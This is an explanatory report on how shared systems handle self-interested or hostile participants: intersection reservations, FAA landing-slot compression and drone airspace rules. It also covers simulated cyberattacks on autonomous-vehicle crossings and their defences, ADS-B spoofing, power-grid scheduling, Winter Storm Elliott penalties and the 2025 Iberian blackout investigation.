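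First-come, first-served (FCFS) does worse where a big road meets a small one. In another of their examples, each car from a one-lane road takes up as much of the crossing as three cars from a three-lane road. FCFS, which serves whoever has waited longest, causes a total delay of 96 seconds, twice the 48 seconds under a traffic light that favours the big road.

### Airlines that kept quiet about delays

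Airlines face similar pressures when they share landing slots, and US rules once gave them a reason to hide delays and cancellations. When fog or storms reduce the number of aircraft an airport can land, the FAA gives each flight a later arrival slot and holds it on the ground so that it arrives in time for that slot. Waiting on the ground is cheaper and safer than circling. To plan well, the FAA needs to know which flights are late or cancelled.

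Under the old rules, an airline that reported a delay or cancellation could lose its slot. Suppose fog delays every landing by an hour and one aircraft needs a 20-minute repair. If the airline doesn't report the repair, mechanics can do it during the hour's wait and the flight loses no more time. If the airline reports it first, the flight joins the queue 20 minutes later and still has to wait an hour. An airline that reported a cancellation could lose the slot to a competitor. Airlines therefore withheld this information, and slots went unused.

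The FAA began to ration slots by the original published schedule, so a flight no longer lost its place when its airline reported a delay. An airline that cancelled a flight also kept the slot and could use it for another of its own flights. The FAA also introduced a procedure called compression, which rewarded airlines for releasing slots they couldn't use. A released slot goes to the next flight that can use it. The airline that released it gets that flight's old slot, or a later one if it can't use that one either.

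Suppose four flights belong to three airlines, Red, Blue and Green, and bad weather leaves one landing slot every ten minutes.

| Flight | Scheduled arrival | Slot by original schedule | Slot after Blue 1 is cancelled, with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| Blue 1 | 9:05 | 9:10 | none |
| Green | 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:10 |
| Blue 2 | 9:15 | 9:30 | 9:20 |

Blue cancels its first flight and still owns the 9:10 slot, but its second flight can't arrive before 9:15. Without compression, Blue gains nothing by giving up the slot, and if it keeps it, the runway is empty at 9:10. Compression moves Green up to 9:10 and gives Blue Green's old slot at 9:20. Both Green's flight and Blue's second flight land ten minutes earlier, so Blue has a reason to report the cancellation at once.

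Compression rewards honesty in this example, but it doesn't let an airline choose who gets a slot it owns but can't use. Suppose Blue, Red and Green hold slots at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20, and either Red or Green could land at 9:00. Blue's aircraft needs a repair and can't arrive before 9:20. Compression moves Red to 9:00, Green to 9:10 and Blue to 9:20. If Blue and Green had swapped slots instead, Blue would still have landed at 9:20, Green would have landed at 9:00 rather than 9:10, and Red would have kept its 9:10 slot. Green may have a plane full of connecting passengers and be willing to do Blue a favour in return for the earlier slot. But compression gives Red first claim to Blue's slot because Red is next in line.

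This affects incentives as well as fairness. If two airlines gain more by trading with each other than by releasing a slot to everyone, they have a reason to withhold the slot from the common pool until they have made a deal.

### Drone operators and early filing

Where drone flights of equal priority may not overlap, ASTM's rule favours the one planned first, which helps operators who can plan ahead. A firm that inspects the same bridge every Tuesday can file well in advance, while a pharmacy learns of an urgent delivery a few minutes before take-off. The pharmacy is at the same disadvantage as the main-road cars that couldn't book until they had got through another crossing.

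The rule also rewards operators for reserving airspace they may not need. A delivery company could file flights along its busiest routes for the whole afternoon and cancel the ones it doesn't need. It could also reserve larger blocks of airspace than its drones require. Power plant developers have similar reasons to file speculative requests for grid connections. ASTM's logging requirement would help a regulator find operators who file often but rarely fly, but the standard sets no penalty for this.

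Each remedy tried on roads and at airports would change who benefits. If suppliers collected requests for a few minutes and decided on them together, as Vasirani and Ossowski's manager does, filing a day early would no longer help. A fee for unused blocks would discourage guessing, but a large company could afford more guesses than a small one. Compression would give operators a reason to release blocks early, but only if they had other flights that could use what they got in return, which a company with one drone in the air usually lacks.

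Landing sites suit auctions better, because a pad can take only one aircraft at a time. But an operator that wins a landing pad also needs a takeoff site and a clear route between the two, all at matching times, so it would have to bid for all three together, like a car bidding for every tile on its path. Separate second-price auctions for each pad would leave some operators paying for a pad they can't reach.

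Regulators would also have to decide whether to treat flights or operators equally. Equal treatment of flights gives an operator with 500 drones far more of the airspace than one with five, while equal treatment of operators gives the large one a reason to split itself into a hundred small companies.

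## What can an attacker do to an intersection manager or a drone traffic system?

An attacker may only want to stop everyone else from moving, whereas a drone operator that splits itself into a hundred small companies still wants to fly drones. The attacker can pose as a hundred cars or drones that don't exist. The evidence about attacks on reservation-based crossings comes from simulations.

An attacker can falsify an identity, a vehicle's state (such as its position, speed or size), the demand for the crossing, or a report of an accident. At a crossing like Dresner and Stone's, these lies would have different consequences.

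| False information | Example | Delay | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One car requests reservations for 20 cars that don't exist | Yes, because tiles stand empty | Only if real cars steer by the fake cars' positions |
| State | A car reports that it has left the crossing while it is still inside | Possible | Yes, because the manager gives its tiles to another car |
| Demand | Someone floods the manager with Requests | Yes, because real cars wait for answers | No, if cars without an answer stop at the line |
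| Incident | Someone reports a crash that didn't happen | Yes, because the manager stops traffic | Unlikely, though sudden braking carries some risk |

Most of these attacks cause nothing worse than delay, because the manager refuses requests when there is doubt. But this caution makes delay easy to cause, since an attacker only has to create doubt.

### Ghost cars

In *Evaluations of Cyberattacks on Cooperative Control of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues simulated attacks on a system that lets cars decide more for themselves than Dresner and Stone's does. A roadside unit lists cars in order of arrival and tells each car which others to keep clear of. The cars then choose their own speeds, using the positions the unit passes on.

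In the first attack, a fake car joined the list at a crossing and moved slowly even though nothing was in front of it. Within seven minutes, traffic had built up on the fake car's road and on others, because the unit keeps a single list for all the roads.

The second attack caused a collision where two roads merge. Each car keeps its distance from the car immediately ahead of it. The fake car accelerated to full speed and passed through the real car in front. The real car behind kept its distance from the fake car and hit the real car that the fake one had passed through. Under Dresner and Stone's protocol, the fake car could have held tiles but couldn't have caused a collision this way, because the manager checks every path against every reservation.

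In the third attack, an attacker intercepted the unit's messages at a roundabout and added a constant error to one car's data. Another car relied on the altered data and hit the first car where their paths met. The study also mentions jamming, but the closest thing it simulated was a three-second delay in one car's data. The car that received the delayed data braked hard, and so did the cars behind it.

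Ahmad and colleagues ran one example of each attack, which shows that these collisions are possible but not how likely they are. A real car with working radar might detect the vehicle it was about to hit, unless its designers had programmed it to ignore its sensors inside the crossing, as Dresner and Stone do.

### Dropped and delayed requests

*The Impact of Cyberattacks on Safe and Efficient Operations* (McManus, 2021) measured the effect of attacks across a network of 18 city crossings. Each run covered 25 minutes, including five to fill the roads with traffic. In one attack, cars' reservation requests disappeared. In the other, cars had valid reservations but sped up for the crossing two to five seconds late. McManus varied the number of crossings under attack and the chance that each attempt succeeded. Each combination was run five times, and the table shows the averages for a 75% chance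 of success.

| Crossings attacked | Trip time, dropped requests | Crashes, dropped requests | Trip time, delayed cars | Crashes, delayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 seconds | 0 | 326 seconds | 0 |
| 1 | 332 seconds | 2 | 332 seconds | 2 |
| 6 | 368 seconds | 10 | 366 seconds | 9 |
| 12 | 393 seconds | 21 | 396 seconds | 20 |

With 12 crossings under attack, trips took about 21% longer. Attacking a single crossing had little effect on the network as a whole.

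Under Dresner and Stone's rules, a car that gets no answer stops at the line, so a dropped request shouldn't by itself cause a crash. Crashes occur in McManus's simulation because the attack also makes the car register that it has received its instructions, so it drives in as if the crossing were clear. Jamming the radio alone would have this effect only if the designers had made the car treat silence as permission. Otherwise, the attacker would also have to alter the car's software.

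The crash totals also depend heavily on how the simulation handles a crash. After a crash, traffic moves slowly past for five minutes, and the crossing is then immune to attack for another five, so each crossing can have only two or three crashes per run. When the success rate of attacks on 12 crossings rose from 25% to 75%, the average number of crashes rose only from 15 to 21. The simulated cars had almost no sensors for avoiding collisions, so the totals don't predict what would happen on a real road.

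### What a certificate proves

Digital signatures prevent some of the most dangerous attacks. Without them, an attacker could send a Cancel in another car's name, and the manager would give that car's tiles to others while it was still approaching. If an authority issues certificates to registered cars, the manager can check that a message came from one of them and that nobody has changed it.

A signed message can still be false. Kang, Yu and colleagues point out in *NWADE* that an attacker can take over a car that has already proved its identity. Checking a car's past behaviour doesn't solve this, because the attacker can choose a car with an excellent record.

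A car may hold certificates for more than one identity. The credential system designed for connected vehicles in the United States gives each car a set of pseudonyms, because anyone with a few radio receivers could track a car that always used the same certificate. According to Yurkovich (2022), in *RSU-Based Intrusion Detection and Autonomous Intersection Response Systems*, an attacker would have at least 20 pseudonyms. One car could therefore send 20 requests with valid signatures and appear to be 20 cars. Aiyer and colleagues' backup service prevents this by limiting each member to one identity, but doing so here would take away drivers' privacy.

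### Roadside sensors

The system therefore has to check whether the cars exist and are at their reported positions. *R2IM* (Dedinsky, 2019) does this with sensors at the crossing, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

When a car first makes contact, the sensors check whether a real vehicle is near the crossing. If there isn't one, the manager warns other cars and blocks the network address that sent the message. If the car is real, it sends its position and speed, and the manager replies with a time and speed of arrival. The sensors then keep comparing the car's movements with its expected path. If it strays too far, by up to 15 metres at the point where it changes speed, the manager treats it as rogue. It tells every other car to stop, waits for the rogue car to leave and gives the others new times.

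Stopping the others helps only if they have room to stop, so the manager also spaces cars further apart. Dedinsky assumes a top speed of 20 metres per second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of

v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres

Suppose the first car approaches a crossing 12 metres wide at 10 metres per second. Once it is 25 metres away, it may be unable to stop in time, and it needs another 3.7 seconds to reach the far side. If the second car goes rogue, it can cover 74 metres in that time at top speed. The manager therefore keeps the second car at least 74 metres from the crossing when the first car is 25 metres away, plus the distance the second car could travel before the sensors detected that it had gone rogue.

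Dedinsky compared this system with an earlier one that had no sensors, running a million simulations of each kind of failure. The earlier system had 159,336 crashes when the first of two cars slowed down out of control, and 38,331 when the second car sped up out of control. The system with sensors had none in either case, but its extra spacing reduced capacity from about 720 cars per lane per hour to about 180.

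The zero depends on sensors that never miss anything and on only one rogue car at a time. Dedinsky describes the check for fake cars but gives no results for it. With imperfect sensors, a real car hidden behind a lorry could look fake and the manager would block it, though the car would at least stop because it wouldn't get an arrival time. A subtler weakness is that the manager averages the position a car reports with the one the sensors detect, giving more reliable sensors more weight. If the sensors had 90% of the weight, a car that lied by 50 metres would still shift the manager's record by five metres, the length of a car.

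### Neighbours as witnesses

Kang and colleagues use the sensors that driverless cars already carry. Their system also requires the manager's instructions to pass a check, because an attacker might have taken over the manager.

For each short period, the manager puts the travel plans of all arriving cars into a block, signs it and sends it to every car. Each block contains a code calculated from the previous block, so the manager can't change an old plan or give different cars different versions without being detected. Every car checks the signature, the code and whether any two plans would lead to a collision. If a check fails, the car leaves the crossing by the safest route it can find and warns the others.

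The cars also watch one another. Each plan describes the vehicle, including its make, model and colour, so a car can match the plan to a neighbour it sees. If the neighbour's position or speed differs too much from its plan, the car reports it and attaches its sensor data. The manager checks with its own camera if it has one. Otherwise, it asks the cars around the suspect. If most of them confirm the report, the manager tells cars to avoid the suspect, then asks a second group of cars in case the first group was lying. If the report is false, the manager cancels the alarm and records who raised it. A car that gets no answer assumes the manager is compromised and leaves on its own.

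Kang and colleagues simulated up to ten malicious cars at crossings with 20 to 120 cars a minute. The detection system caught every car that broke its plan when the intersection manager was honest, and more than 80% of them when the manager was working with the attackers. Detection took less than 0.36 seconds, the time a car at 80 kilometres per hour takes to travel eight metres.

False reports about other cars never made cars evacuate when the manager was honest and there were five attackers or fewer. With ten attackers, the reported success rate was 5%. With a dishonest manager, it rose to 9% for five attackers and 14% for ten. False reports that the manager had issued dangerous plans always failed, because every car could check the plans itself. These rates are rough, because Kang and colleagues ran only ten rounds of each test. They also don't explain what the 5% is a share of, and it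 can't be a share of ten rounds.

The method works only if most witnesses are honest. Kang and colleagues consider a car with 20 others around it, where an attacker needs 11 to win the vote. If each car has a 10% chance of being both hacked and nearby, they put the attacker's chance of controlling 11 at 0.1¹¹, or one in 100 billion. This calculation assumes that the attacker has to break into each car separately. If 11 of the 20 cars run the same software, one flaw could be enough to take over all 11. The attacker may not even need 11 cars if the manager counts each pseudonym as a separate witness. On a quiet road at night, two malicious cars could outvote the only honest one.

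The order of the checks also helps an attacker who only wants to cause delay. The manager starts the evacuation before the second group answers, so a false alarm that passes the first vote disrupts traffic even if the second group rejects it. Waiting for the second group would prevent this, but would leave cars near a real attacker for longer.

### Trust scores

In *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023) give each car a trust score between 0 and 1 and update it continually, whereas a vote divides cars into honest and dishonest ones. They don't rely on roadside cameras, which they consider too sparse and less reliable with age.

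The score depends on four checks. Cars that should be able to see the vehicle must report seeing it. Its first reported position must be consistent, its later movements must be physically possible, and it must obey the rules on speed and distance. The roadside unit adds up the evidence for and against the car, giving less weight to old evidence and to checks that involve cars it doesn't trust:

trust = R/(R + P + h)

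Here R is the evidence in the car's favour, P is the evidence against it and h is a constant that keeps new cars' scores low. In the simulations, passing a check added 0.6 to R. Failing one added 1,000 to P if nobody saw the car, 100 if its starting position was inconsistent, 50 if its movements were impossible and 1 if it broke a rule.

Suppose h is 1 and a car has built up an R of 24. Its score is 24/25, or 0.96, which is above the 0.9 needed for full trust. If the cars around it then report that they can't see it, its score falls to 24/1,025, or about 0.02. If it instead drives too close to another car once, its score falls only to 24/26, or 0.92, and it stays fully trusted.

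A low score makes other cars more careful. Normally, a car keeps clear only of the car immediately ahead of it at each point where their paths meet. If the car ahead isn't trusted, the car behind also keeps clear of the next one ahead, and so on until it reaches a trusted car. In the earlier attack, the car behind the fake one would therefore have kept its distance from the real car ahead of the fake one too. The unit can also move cars with low scores to the back of the queue.

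Ahmad and colleagues prove that this prevents collisions if the unit is honest, attackers don't crash their own cars into others, and a violation lowers a car's score quickly enough. In simulations where 2% to 15% of cars were fake, moving low-scoring cars back reduced real cars' travel times. Ahmad and colleagues don't give detection or false-alarm rates. A related rule gives lower priority to lanes with unusually slow cars. With two to eight such cars, average travel times were 4.5 to 5 minutes without the rule and at most 74 seconds with it.

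Mistakes are fairly harmless in this system. If fog hides an honest car from other cars, it gets a low score and waits longer, but it can still cross. The checks are weaker against a real car that an attacker has taken over. Other cars can see it and its movements are physically possible, so it can build up a high score before it does anything wrong.

### One car with twenty names

Yurkovich studied how a manager might recognise attacks from cars' messages alone, and what it should do next. Connected cars regularly broadcast their position, speed and direction. Yurkovich trained several programs on simulated broadcasts to recognise 19 kinds of attack, including fake cars, replayed messages and floods of messages. The programs used changes between consecutive messages and reports from other vehicles. Each roadside unit learned what normal traffic looks like at its own location, so a car that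 appeared somewhere unusual stood out.

The most accurate single method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. On average, it classified 99.75% of messages correctly and caught 96% of malicious ones. About 1% of the messages it flagged were innocent. After the first results, Yurkovich relabelled some of the data because the simulator had marked messages inconsistently. This raised the programs' average detection rate for message floods from 69% to 95%.

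Because most messages are honest, a detector can have high accuracy and still miss many malicious ones. In its worst case, the random forest classified 98% of messages correctly but missed nearly a quarter of the malicious ones. About 11% of its alarms were false. These figures imply that roughly 5% of the messages in that test were malicious and that the random forest flagged about 0.5% of the honest ones. If only one message in a thousand were malicious, as might be true on a real road, it would produce about seven false alarms for every correct one.

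A manager that cancelled every suspicious reservation could therefore cause a collision by giving an honest car's tiles to another car. Yurkovich's manager keeps honouring these reservations, even though some probably belong to cars that don't exist. It also compares the delay they cause with the delay of switching to traffic lights, whose signals it would send to cars by radio. If the lights would cause less delay, it lets the cars that can't safely stop finish crossing, stops the rest and starts the lights. It returns to reservations once every car that was in range when the alarm was raised has left.

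In a simulation with one car arriving every two seconds, switching to traffic lights reduced average delay during the attack by 78% compared with a crossing that had no defence. The lights don't depend on anything the cars report, so fake requests can't delay the cars further. But an attacker can still force the switch with only four to six fake requests in light and moderate traffic, or ten in the heaviest traffic tested, and a car with 20 pseudonyms can send that many. The defence limits the damage to roughly the delay of an ordinary traffic light, which is reasonable given that the manager can't reliably identify the attack.

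### False positions in the air

False position reports are a problem for aircraft too. Many aircraft broadcast their identity, position and speed through a system called ADS-B, which air traffic controllers and other aircraft use to track them. The broadcasts aren't encrypted or signed, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can fake messages from an aircraft that doesn't exist. Security researchers have demonstrated this in laboratories.

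An attacker can also make a real aircraft broadcast a false position. ADS-B relies on satellite navigation, and an attacker on the ground can imitate the satellites' signals so that the aircraft calculates the wrong position. Airline crews flying near war zones have often reported such interference in recent years. Requiring signed broadcasts would stop an attacker from inventing an aircraft, but it wouldn't stop this attack, because the aircraft would sign its own false position.

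Controllers can catch both kinds of error by comparing when a message reaches independent receivers on the ground. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. Suppose two receivers are 60 kilometres apart and an aircraft reports that it is above the midpoint between them. Its message should reach both at the same time. If the message instead comes from a ground transmitter 10 kilometres from one receiver and 50 from the other, it reaches the farther one about 133 millionths of a second later. An attacker could avoid detection by standing halfway between the two, but a third receiver elsewhere would make this much harder. With four or more receivers, controllers can use a method called multilateration to calculate where the signal came from without using the reported position.

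The positions that drones report for conformance monitoring are harder to check. Hills and buildings block signals from a drone 60 metres above the ground, so perhaps only one receiver will pick them up. Radar doesn't need the aircraft's cooperation, but it has trouble detecting small objects close to the ground.

False reports could also close airspace to drones. If drones have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, an attacker could divert them by broadcasting the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist. Under the ASTM standard, an attacker who took over a supplier's software could falsely mark a drone's plan as contingent, which would force other suppliers to plan new flights around everywhere the drone might go. If those suppliers waited for proof, they would create a danger whenever a drone really had lost control. They can ask for the drone's position, but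 the answer would come from the same compromised software.

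## How does a grid operator schedule power plants it does not own?

Supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment, so the operator has to line up enough plants in advance. Owners make offers for their plants. A day ahead, the operator chooses which plants will run (commitment), and on the day it tells each one how much to produce (dispatch). Meters record what each plant delivers, and the operator works out who owes what (settlement). In some countries, including Spain, a separate company runs the main market, and the grid operator checks whether the network can handle the resulting schedule.

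### From offer to payment

In an offer, the owner gives a price per megawatt-hour, the plant's maximum and minimum output, and its start-up time. The operator can't inspect the plant, so at this stage all of these are the owner's claims.

The grid operator commits plants a day ahead because some are slow to start. A cold coal plant can take most of a day, and it burns fuel long before it sells any power.

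Demand never quite matches the forecast, so the operator recalculates throughout the day, often every five minutes. Each time it solves the same problem:

minimise c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

subject to p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = D, and minimumᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ maximumᵢ for every plant i

Here pᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ is its offered price and D is demand. Real operators also include the limits of each power line.

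Suppose plant A offers 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, plant B offers 100 MW at $50, and demand is 150 MW. The cheapest option is to run A at full output and take the other 50 MW from B, at a total offered cost of $4,500 an hour. One more megawatt would have to come from B, so B's offer sets the price, and both plants receive $50. If the offers reflect true costs, A earns $5,000 an hour and spends $2,000, while B breaks even. A gains nothing by raising its offer to $30, because the price would still be $50, but B gains by raising its offer, because A can't supply the last 50 MW. Some companies have exploited this kind of position.

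A plant's operating limits can change this result. If B can't run below 60 MW, A has to drop to 90. The next megawatt would then come from A, so the price falls to $20 and B loses $1,800 an hour by doing what the operator asked. US operators usually cover such losses with a separate payment, since otherwise owners would stop offering plants like B.

In most US markets, a plant receives the day-ahead price for the energy it promised and must buy any shortfall at the real-time price. Suppose B sold 50 megawatt-hours at $50 each, for $2,500, but breaks down after producing 30. If the shortage pushes the real-time price to $200, B owes $4,000 for the missing 20 and loses $1,500 before fuel costs. The charge is the same whether B was careless, unlucky or lying, and the operator meters B's output, so it doesn't have to rely on B's own report.

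### A few seconds to replace a lost plant

Any plant can stop without warning, and billing its owner afterwards doesn't replace the lost power. The operator therefore keeps spare capacity at least as large as the biggest single loss the grid could suffer, usually its largest plant or a major cable. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, because a grid with N parts has to keep working after losing any one of them.

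Spare capacity takes time to respond. In the meantime, the missing energy comes from the heavy spinning generators in the other plants, which slow down as they give it up. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe, so the frequency starts to fall at once. It initially falls at a rate of

df/dt = ΔP·f/(2HS)

where ΔP is the lost power, f is the normal frequency and S is the total rating of the connected generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the generators could supply their full rated output from their spin alone.

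If an isolated grid with S = 30,000 MW and H = 4 seconds loses a 1,000 MW plant, its frequency falls by 1,000 × 50/(2 × 4 × 30,000), or about 0.21 hertz per second. If the grid starts disconnecting customers at 49 hertz, that leaves about 4.8 seconds to respond, or 1.6 seconds if 3,000 MW is lost at once. If solar panels, which don't spin, replace half of the generators, both times halve. Joining the grid to neighbours that make it ten times larger would extend the 4.8 seconds to 48, which is one reason countries connect their grids.

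Five seconds is too short for a phone call, so plants respond automatically. Each one measures the local frequency and produces more as it falls. With a common setting, a fall of 0.4 hertz makes a plant add 16% of its capacity. Plants totalling 6,000 MW would together add nearly 1,000 MW, provided they had kept that much in reserve. This needs no messages, and unlike a crossing manager's radio warning, a fall in frequency reaches every plant on the grid.

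If the frequency keeps falling, relays at substations disconnect blocks of customers until demand matches the remaining supply. This is the grid's last fail-safe default. It is harsher than refusing new cars at an intersection because it cuts off people who are already being served so that everyone else keeps their power.

Planning for the biggest single loss works well when plants fail one at a time, but badly when something makes many fail together.

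### Winter Storm Elliott

On 23 and 24 December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought a sudden freeze to the area served by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states. Demand rose as plants were breaking down. PJM lost more than 40,000 MW of generation, many times the output of its largest plant. Gas-fired plants accounted for 70% of the outages and coal plants for 16%. PJM used emergency measures and didn't have to cut off customers.

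PJM's capacity market pays many plant owners in advance for promising to run when the grid needs them, so in effect PJM reserves their plants. Under *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023), from the federal energy regulator FERC, a plant that produces less than PJM expects during an emergency pays a charge, and PJM gives the money to plants that produce more than it expects. PJM excuses a plant only if PJM had approved the outage for planned work or maintenance, or had itself chosen not to schedule the plant or to reduce its output, so a plant that fails because of a frozen pipe still pays.

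The charges came to about $1.8 billion. Between March and June 2023, owners filed 15 complaints. Among other things, they argued that PJM had forecast demand badly, skipped steps before declaring emergencies and charged plants it never called on. Constellation and Vistra, two companies due large bonuses, opposed settlement talks because any cut in the charges would also cut their bonuses. FERC preferred a deal to years of litigation, and in December 2023 it approved one that reduced the charges by 31.7%. That left about $1.25 billion, according to the American Public Power Association. According to PJM's *Performance Assessment Interval Settlement Implementation* (2024), companies in bankruptcy didn't get the reduction, and certain parties got a further $11.9 million off.

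PJM admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement did not change its rules (PJM, 2023). But five months earlier, FERC had accepted a narrower definition of the emergencies that trigger charges. An emergency now triggers charges only if PJM is short of reserves and is also using certain emergency procedures.

A charge like this can only work months before a storm, when the owner is deciding whether to pay for insulation or backup fuel. Cutting the charge by nearly a third after the storm weakens that incentive and takes money from the owners whose plants ran. But a charge large enough to bankrupt an owner may close a plant that the grid needs next winter, and PJM can't collect more than a company has.

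### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate and published their final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the results, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage.

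Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Operators control voltage with reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment in every cycle without doing work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Long power lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltage tends to rise on a lightly loaded network.

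In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth between regions. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and connecting more lines, but this spread less current over more lines, which raised the voltage in Spain. The table shows the last minute and a half, using times from ENTSO-E's briefing and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

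| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
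| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, which is measured in Mvar. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the final report as showing that the Granada plants were absorbing 165 Mvar just before they disconnected. Without them, the voltage rose further and triggered the protective equipment at the next plants.

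These three losses came to about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds. Grid operators in continental Europe jointly keep 3,000 MW ready for sudden losses, so they could probably have replaced the missing power if the voltage hadn't kept rising. Instead, more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine. Engineers restored Portugal's grid by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's by about 4 a.m.

### Who was supposed to hold the voltage down?

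Spain relied mainly on its conventional plants (gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric). The rules required each plant to absorb or supply a set amount of reactive power, depending on the voltage, at least 75% of the time. The panel found that several large plants had fallen short. Some of them seemed to be using the manufacturer's default settings. Miguel de Simón Martín, an engineering professor quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, says the reason for the shortfall is still unclear. ENTSO-E adds that some plants may have had exemptions.

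Many renewable plants made the voltage rise worse even though they followed their rules. They absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha use a typical proportion of about a fifth, so the 500 MW drop in output removed roughly 100 Mvar of absorption just as the voltage was climbing.

Other plants disconnected too early because their owners had set the protective equipment to trip below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand, or to trip instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Even correct settings left little margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe stops at 420. Some Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435, so they could disconnect at a voltage that the operator still considered acceptable.

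A plant disconnects to protect its own equipment, much as a car might brake inside a crossing to protect its passengers. In Spain, each plant that disconnected put more strain on the others.

### How the monitoring missed it

The 75% rule used hourly samples, so a plant could fail to control voltage for six hours a day and still comply. Samples an hour apart also can't show whether a plant reacts within seconds. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, said no rule specified how fast conventional plants had to react. Plants would have lost money for failing to deliver energy but not for missing the 75% target, so their owners had little reason to check the settings.

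Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, depended on these plants. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains that the operator calculates the minimum conventional generation it needs each day to control voltage. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) adds that the operator always assumes in these calculations that every plant meets its obligations. If five plants each provided half of what the rules required, the operator would plan for five plants but have the equivalent of two and a half.

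The operator was also measuring the voltage in a different place from the plants. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400-kilovolt network was at 417.9 kilovolts, which is acceptable even under the stricter European limit. But plants often measure voltage on their own side of a transformer, where it can be relatively higher. Operators had even less information about rooftop solar panels and other installations below 1 MW. Many of these also disconnected, and together they made a noticeable difference.

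The voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026). This didn't count as a voltage violation on the official scale for classifying incidents, because a violation has to last more than 30 seconds. The panel couldn't establish why some plants had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault records.

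Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC (2026), has since recommended regular inspections of protective equipment and checks on how plants perform after their initial certification. Like the entry tests for drone traffic suppliers, certification covers only performance on the day of the test.

### Why cutting off customers didn't help

Spain and Portugal both had automatic schemes for disconnecting customers, and the panel found that both worked as designed. But low frequency triggers these schemes, and the frequency stayed close to normal while the voltage climbed. Kaschnitz puts the point of no return at 12:33:18, about when the frequency began to drop.

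Disconnecting customers is also the wrong remedy for high voltage, because it reduces the current in the lines and removes equipment that was absorbing reactive power, both of which raise the voltage further. The schemes were meant to protect the grid against a shortage of power, but by the time there was one, its cause was high voltage, which they could only make worse.

More spinning generators wouldn't have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, according to the panel's simulations. A larger H slows the fall in frequency, but the generators disconnected too quickly for that to help. Extra capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse. Spain already had some in its shunt reactors, which are large coils built for this purpose, and about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had switched off some of the rest minutes earlier, when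 the swings briefly made the voltage too low, and they had to switch it back on by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically, having renewable plants respond to voltage, and keeping Spain's network below 420 kilovolts. It also wants regulators to back the rules with incentives and penalties. None of this needs new technology, but the recommendations are voluntary.

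### The argument over blame

The panel assigned no liability, and both sides have used its report to defend themselves. Red Eléctrica (2026) said it "did not fail". It points out that the panel did not list the company's scheduling among the causes, and that at least nine plants or groups of plants disconnected incorrectly, whereas the rules require the grid to survive the loss of only one. It also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout didn't happen if the conventional plants absorbed more reactive power. Red Eléctrica (2025) had stressed that the first disconnections were in local distribution networks, which it doesn't run.

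The large electricity companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for the blackout. Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, says it ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from plants whose generators spin in step with the grid. She also accuses it of ignoring repeated warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). One speaker at an inquiry in the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, said companies including Iberdrola had reported abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and that morning.

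These accounts are compatible. If the operator schedules few conventional plants, it has a small margin, and if those plants do less than they should, the margin shrinks further. A simulation showing that better behaviour by the plants would have prevented the blackout doesn't rule out that scheduling more plants would have prevented it too. Red Eléctrica's claim that it didn't fail is also hard to reconcile with the slow manual switching of reactors, which the panel lists among the causes. The Spanish government's report, published in June 2025, spread the blame more widely. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) summarises the report's findings as too little capacity to control voltage, poor planning and premature disconnections.

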